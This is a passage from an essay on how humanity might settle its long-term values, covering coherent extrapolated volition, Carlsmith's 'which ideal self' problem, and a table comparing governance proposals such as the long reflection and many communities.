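The AI should also be slower to act on a "yes" than on a "no". If people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, that would be a poor reason to make everyone eat it now, but a good reason to stop people from destroying it. Where humanity's path depends on decisions people haven't yet made, the AI should leave the options open.

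At its best, this plan would give people the benefits of a long reflection without the wait. Yudkowsky hoped it would reveal which present practices later generations will see as crimes, as people now see slavery. The programmers wouldn't have to write their own morality into the machine. If some scripture were the source of all goodness, better-informed people would presumably discover that, and the AI would act accordingly. If people's extrapolated wishes were against the arrangement, the system would replace itself or shut down, with no vote needed.

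But somebody still has to decide whose wishes count, and a different choice might produce a different future. The plan starts from the wishes of humankind, by which its author meant the six billion people then alive. Animals and future generations would matter only as far as those people would care about them on reflection.

The programmers would also have to decide how to weigh wishes. In the original design, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity could cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. For the two to balance, each person in the minority would have to count six times as much as each person in the majority. Setting that ratio would be like choosing the voting rule for a constitutional convention. The design would also give extra influence to people with intense and settled convictions, which would favor the growing community over easy-going doubters.

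Within days of writing this, Yudkowsky decided that the weighing rules probably shouldn't be part of the starting design, because people who had to compromise over how to get rid of compromise might never manage it. A unanimous exit rule has the same fault. The change makes the plan more flexible, but it leaves even more to the programmers' initial choices. He concedes that they must pick a starting point, and that different starting definitions might each lead to a different stable result.

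### Which ideal self?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is one right way to idealise even a single person. In 2021 he imagined Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with complete information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons the present Carlsmith can't follow. Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him that would be a terrible mistake. If values exist independently of what anyone thinks, Galaxy Joe might know better. But on the view Carlsmith is examining, a person's values just are whatever their ideal self would value, so he first has to know whether Galaxy Joe is his ideal self or an alien who used to be him.

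His more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. Whether the ideal self remains an altruist or becomes an egoist depends on whether it has read the book. People who have read the novel will say it opened their eyes, while people who haven't will say it brainwashes its readers.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure and finds problems with each:

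- **Give the person all the facts.** Facts alone don't settle which of two conflicting wishes should win, and the order in which someone learns them could change where they end up.
- **Use the procedure the person favours now.** People are often torn about how to reflect, as they are about everything else. This method would also put their present opinions about reflection beyond correction.
- **Use the procedure the ideal self would favour.** This is circular, and it is too easy to satisfy. Someone who had been through brainwashing might heartily approve of it.

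Different procedures may still lead to many of the same conclusions. Carlsmith is confident that hardly any plausible ideal version of himself would spend its resources on eating bricks. This fits the plan, which treats a "no" as more reliable than a "yes". An AI could be very useful if it only warned people against acts that nearly every idealised version of them would regret, and it would need much less power than one that carried out their supposed wishes.

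Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their ideal selves as advisers, whom they can ignore if they choose. That seems wise for one person, but eight billion people would need votes, delegates and courts to settle whether to take the advice when they disagree about it. If they skipped those and let the AI act on its own conclusions, they would be doing what MacAskill called reckless in 2018.

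### The alternatives compared

The entries in the table apply if each proposal works roughly as its supporters intend. The row for the long reflection describes a protected period with a short list of banned acts.

| Proposal | Stasis | Central power | Exit | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Little at first, more as growth approaches the limits set by the ban | Enough to stop every banned act anywhere | Depends on the exit rule, and nobody may leave for other stars before then | People who are unsure what matters and lose little by waiting |
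| Decoupling | None, until people are ready to settle other stars | Enough to secure property and to police manipulation and binding commitments | Each person may stop deliberating at any time | Whoever owns most when it begins |
| Continuous reflection | Only delays to particular proposals | Enough to refuse an irreversible proposal whenever one comes up | No end date, because the reflection never finishes | Whoever is in office or most persuasive when each choice arrives |
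| Many communities | Limits on territory and on claims in space | Enough to keep the peace, guarantee exit, protect children and guard borders | Anyone may leave a community, but no community may leave the framework | Adults who can easily move, and people content for their ideal to exist in one place |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | None | Nearly unlimited, in the hands of an AI | The system stops if people's extrapolated wishes are against it, but individuals can't opt out | Whoever chooses the starting design, and perhaps people with strong, settled wishes |
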